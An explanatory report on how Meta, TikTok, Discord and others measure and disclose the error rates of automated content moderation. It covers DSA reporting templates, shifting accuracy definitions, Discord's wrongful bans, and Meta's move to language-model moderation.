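Meta publishes prevalence, an estimate of the share of content views that go to violating posts. Prevalence reflects what users see, but it depends on the people who label the samples. On Instagram, the estimate for nudity and sexual activity rose from 0.06–0.07% to 0.09–0.11% in the last quarter of 2025. Meta attributes the apparent rise to changes in how it trained reviewers and organised their work, not to more nudity.

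On Facebook, prevalence for the same category then fell from 0.10–0.11% to 0.07–0.08% by the second quarter of 2026. Meta credits large language models with closing gaps in enforcement, but it had announced in March that it was also starting to use AI to measure prevalence, so a change in measurement might explain part of the fall. If the measuring model misses the same content as the enforcing model, the prevalence figure will leave that content out.

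Complaints are another source of evidence about misses. Appeals Centre Europe, which settles disputes between users and platforms out of court, reviewed more than 1,400 decisions to leave reported hate speech online between April 2025 and March 2026. It overturned 70% of them, Courthouse News reports. But people bring a case only when they feel strongly that a platform got it wrong, so the figure does not measure the share of all hate speech that platforms miss. It also does not separate pictures from text.

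### What platforms disclose in the European Union

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires platforms to publish the accuracy and error rate of their automated moderation, according to the European Commission. Since July 2025 they have had to use a common template, set out in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2835* (2024). The template has rows for accuracy, precision and recall, which platforms must fill in separately for each type of moderation system, such as each classifier. They may also report images, video, audio and text separately.

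The instructions give no formula for any of the three measures, so each company chooses its own and explains and justifies it in a comments column. The instructions also specify recall "for automatically removed content", but calculating recall requires data on the violations that the system left up. The largest platforms must break accuracy down by language as well, but those figures exclude violations that lie solely in the images. A platform's accuracy figure for Polish, for example, does not measure how well its nudity filter works.

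TikTok's figures show how much the definition matters. In TikTok's *DSA Transparency report* for September 2023, accuracy was the share of appealed videos and adverts that the company did not reinstate, about 94%. In the next report, for the last quarter of that year, it was the share for which the original decision "was upheld or maintained", and TikTok reported 98.6%. The increase need not mean that the technology improved. Suppose that users appeal 233 out of 1,000 removals and win 14 of the appeals, and that the second definition counts removals without an appeal as maintained:

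```
appealed removals not reinstated      219 / 233     =  94.0%
all removals not overturned           986 / 1,000   =  98.6%
```

The same 14 mistakes could produce both of TikTok's figures. Neither measure counts a wrongful removal that the user didn't bother to contest.

In the second half of 2025, TikTok's systems acted on 93.8% of violating content in the EU without human review, and later checks confirmed 97.6% of the automated decisions as correct, according to Global Dating Insights. That count included comments for the first time, so it combines image analysis with a lot of text moderation. In *TikTok reports 189 million monthly users in the EU*, Drecksler (2026) reports about 104 million removals for the first half of 2026, 94.1% of them by automated systems alone. If 2.4% of those automated removals were still wrong, that would be roughly 2.3 million mistakes in six months. TikTok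 had 3,738 human moderators for the region in that half-year, slightly more than in the previous one but far fewer than the 6,354 in October 2024.

TikTok removed 175.3 million videos worldwide in the last quarter of 2025 and reinstated 8.4 million, equal to 4.8% of removals, according to Business Cafe's *TikTok releases Q4 2025 Community Guidelines Enforcement Report*. This percentage is not an error rate, because it leaves out mistakes that nobody corrected and combines the work of software and people.

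Here are the main figures side by side:

| Company and period | Figure | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| TikTok, September 2023, EU | 94% | Appealed removals that the company did not reinstate |
| TikTok, late 2023, EU | 98.6% | Decisions upheld or maintained |
| TikTok, late 2025, EU | 97.6% | Automated decisions that later checks confirmed |
| Meta, mid-2026, worldwide | 91% and 92% | Sampled actions, automated or human, that people judged correct |

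This table does not show that TikTok's software is better than Meta's. Meta has people relabel a sample of its actions, including those that users never appealed, which is likely to reveal more errors than counting successful appeals. The companies also have different rules and mixtures of content. The European Commission says the common template makes it easy to compare the volume of decisions across platforms, which is a more modest claim than saying it makes their accuracy easy to compare. The published numbers can also change. Snap's *European Union DSA Transparency Report (Version 2.0)* (2026) replaced a version that the company had released less than five weeks earlier.

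Appeals across all platforms suggest a much higher error rate than these figures. Users have appealed 165 million decisions through platforms' internal systems since the DSA took effect, and platforms reversed 30% of them, according to the European Commission. Users are more likely to appeal when they have a good case, so the error rate for all decisions is probably well below 30%. The reversals still amount to about 50 million decisions, and they exclude mistakes that nobody appealed.

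### Discord's wrongful bans

In early July 2026 Discord, a chat platform popular with people who play video games, announced that over the weekend "our safety systems incorrectly triggered and banned around 200 accounts" (quoted in PCWPlus, *A Discord AI-ja tévedésből rakott ki 8000 felhasználót, bocsánatot kérnek*). Washenko (2026), in *A bug in Discord's safety systems incorrectly banned accounts since May*, puts the total number of wrongful bans since May at around 8,200.

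Dellinger (2026) reports in *Discord Goes Ban-Happy, Suspends People for Benign Images* that Discord suspended users over harmless pictures such as chessboards and Minecraft inventories. One user said that Discord had permanently suspended their account for child sexual abuse material over a Minecraft screenshot.

The fullest version of Discord's explanation is in 楊 (2026), in *Discord出大包...AI誤判近萬人被封鎖 傳Minecraft截圖也不行*, a report from Taiwan. Three things went wrong in turn:

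1. Discord's software compares uploads with known illegal material, and it wrongly matched harmless pictures. The company regards some false matches as unavoidable.
2. After a match, the software should have paused the upload until a member of staff had looked at it. Because of a bug, it banned the account instead.
3. When staff cleared the picture, the ban should have ended. A second bug kept it in place.

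The image comparison therefore caused the false matches, but ordinary software bugs turned them into bans. Without the bugs, most of these users would have noticed only a delayed upload.

Many users blamed AI. According to *AI版主出包！Discord坦承審核Bug，大量用戶因無害圖片遭誤封* (楊, 2026), Discord and its chief technology officer, Stanislav Vishnevskiy, who confirmed both bugs, seemed to avoid that word, although the company had earlier described using machine learning against such material. The process Discord described is closer to matching than to prediction, and its explanation leaves unclear whether a neural network made the comparison, so the case is poor evidence about CNN classifiers in particular.

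The Discord case doesn't provide a false-alarm rate either, because calculating one would require the number of pictures Discord checked and the number of false matches that staff cleared without a ban. But it is good evidence that a platform should monitor what its system does to users as well as how accurate its model is. A daily count of accounts still banned after a reviewer had cleared them would have exposed the second bug within days, because that count should have been zero. Discord conceded that it should have noticed sooner. It said it had restored every affected account, but a note added by users on X disputed this.

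### Wrongful bans at Meta

In 2025 many Instagram and Facebook users lost accounts or groups without an explanation they could understand, and many of them suspected that AI was the cause. Meta never confirmed this, so these suspensions cannot count as image analysis errors.

The evidence from 2026 is only a little better. *Meta's AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts* (Constantin, 2026) summarises a New York Times investigation of accounts that Meta had banned. In one case, the accusation concerned images or video. Athenia Rodney, who runs the group JuneteenthNY, lost her accounts over alleged child exploitation material after hackers had taken them over. If the hackers posted such material, the detection may have been correct and the error was holding Rodney responsible. No image model could have prevented that error, because it could not have determined who controlled the accounts.

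Rodney's attempts to appeal also failed until the newspaper intervened. She had sent identity documents, complained to a US regulator and written to Meta staff on LinkedIn. More than 60,000 people have signed a petition asking Meta to explain its bans and to let a person review appeals. *Answer given by Executive Vice-President Virkkunen on behalf of the European Commission* says that platforms in the EU should have qualified staff to ensure that they handle complaints fairly. Slaughter and May's *Commission makes preliminary finding that TikTok and Meta may have breached DSA* reports that the Commission has also reached a preliminary finding that Meta's mechanisms for challenging decisions do not comply with the DSA.

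An older figure comes from internal Meta documents that the whistleblower Frances Haugen leaked. News organisations reported in 2021 that Meta's algorithms for detecting terrorist content had wrongly deleted non-violent Arabic content 77% of the time, a statistic that York and McSherry (2026) call "jarring" in *Automated Moderation Is Here to Stay*, an article for EFF. This presumably means that 77% of the deletions in question were mistakes, a precision of 23%, and not that Meta deleted 77% of harmless Arabic posts. The figure covers only Arabic content and does not separate images from text, so it is stronger evidence of uneven enforcement than of faulty image recognition.

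### Meta's newer AI and its human reviewers

In March, Meta (2026) announced that newer AI systems would take over work from its outside contractors. It promised to deploy each system only after the system had consistently outperformed existing methods, and to keep people involved in the riskiest decisions, such as appeals against disabled accounts. In an early test, the new AI caught twice as much prohibited sexual solicitation as human review teams and made over 60% fewer mistakes.

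Language models have already replaced roughly half of human review requests, and Meta plans to exceed 90% for some types of content by the end of the year, according to The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast*, which summarises Financial Times reporting.

*Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) relays a Guardian report of 25 November 2026 in which employees called Meta's content moderation a mess. They said that the AI often misses nuance, particularly in languages other than English, and removes posts that should stay up. Some remaining teams have half to two-thirds of their former staff, and users find it harder to get mistakes corrected. Meta replied that in its latest tests the new systems made 13% fewer mistakes than people on average and found 10% more violations.

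Both accounts could be true. Suppose that people make mistakes equally often in every language, and that the AI does better than they do in most languages but worse in a few:

```
nine posts in ten, 20% fewer mistakes      0.9 × 0.80   =  0.72
one post in ten, 50% more mistakes         0.1 × 1.50   =  0.15
all posts, compared with people                         =  0.87
```

The AI makes 13% fewer mistakes overall, but users in the last tenth are much worse off. Meta's results may show similar variation. If the AI makes over 60% fewer mistakes on sexual solicitation but only 13% fewer on average, the reduction must be below 13% for some other content, although the two figures come from different tests.

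The 13% is also a relative figure, so its importance depends on the error rate of human reviewers. If nine of every 100 removals by people are wrong, 13% fewer mistakes would leave about 7.8. The statement doesn't define "mistake", so the comparison might cover only wrongful removals or also violations that reviewers left up.

The employees' evidence is also limited, because staff mostly hear about the cases that went wrong, and those cannot provide an error rate for the AI or for the reviewers it replaced. A better test would give the AI and the reviewers the same random sample of real posts, with the same captions and account information. Experts would then judge each decision without knowing whether the AI or a reviewer had made it. Meta would need to publish wrongful removals and missed violations separately, broken down by language and type of content, with pictures separate from text.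 It should also state how much time and training the reviewers had, because a hurried contractor is easier to outperform than a specialist.

Even that test would cover only the first decision. The comparison should also follow cases through appeal, because a system that makes fewer mistakes can still leave more people wrongly banned if its mistakes are harder to reverse. The Oversight Board's *Meta’s Latest Approach Helps Deliver Content Moderation At Scale* calls for regular audits based on actual performance, and for independent oversight whether people or AI make the decisions.
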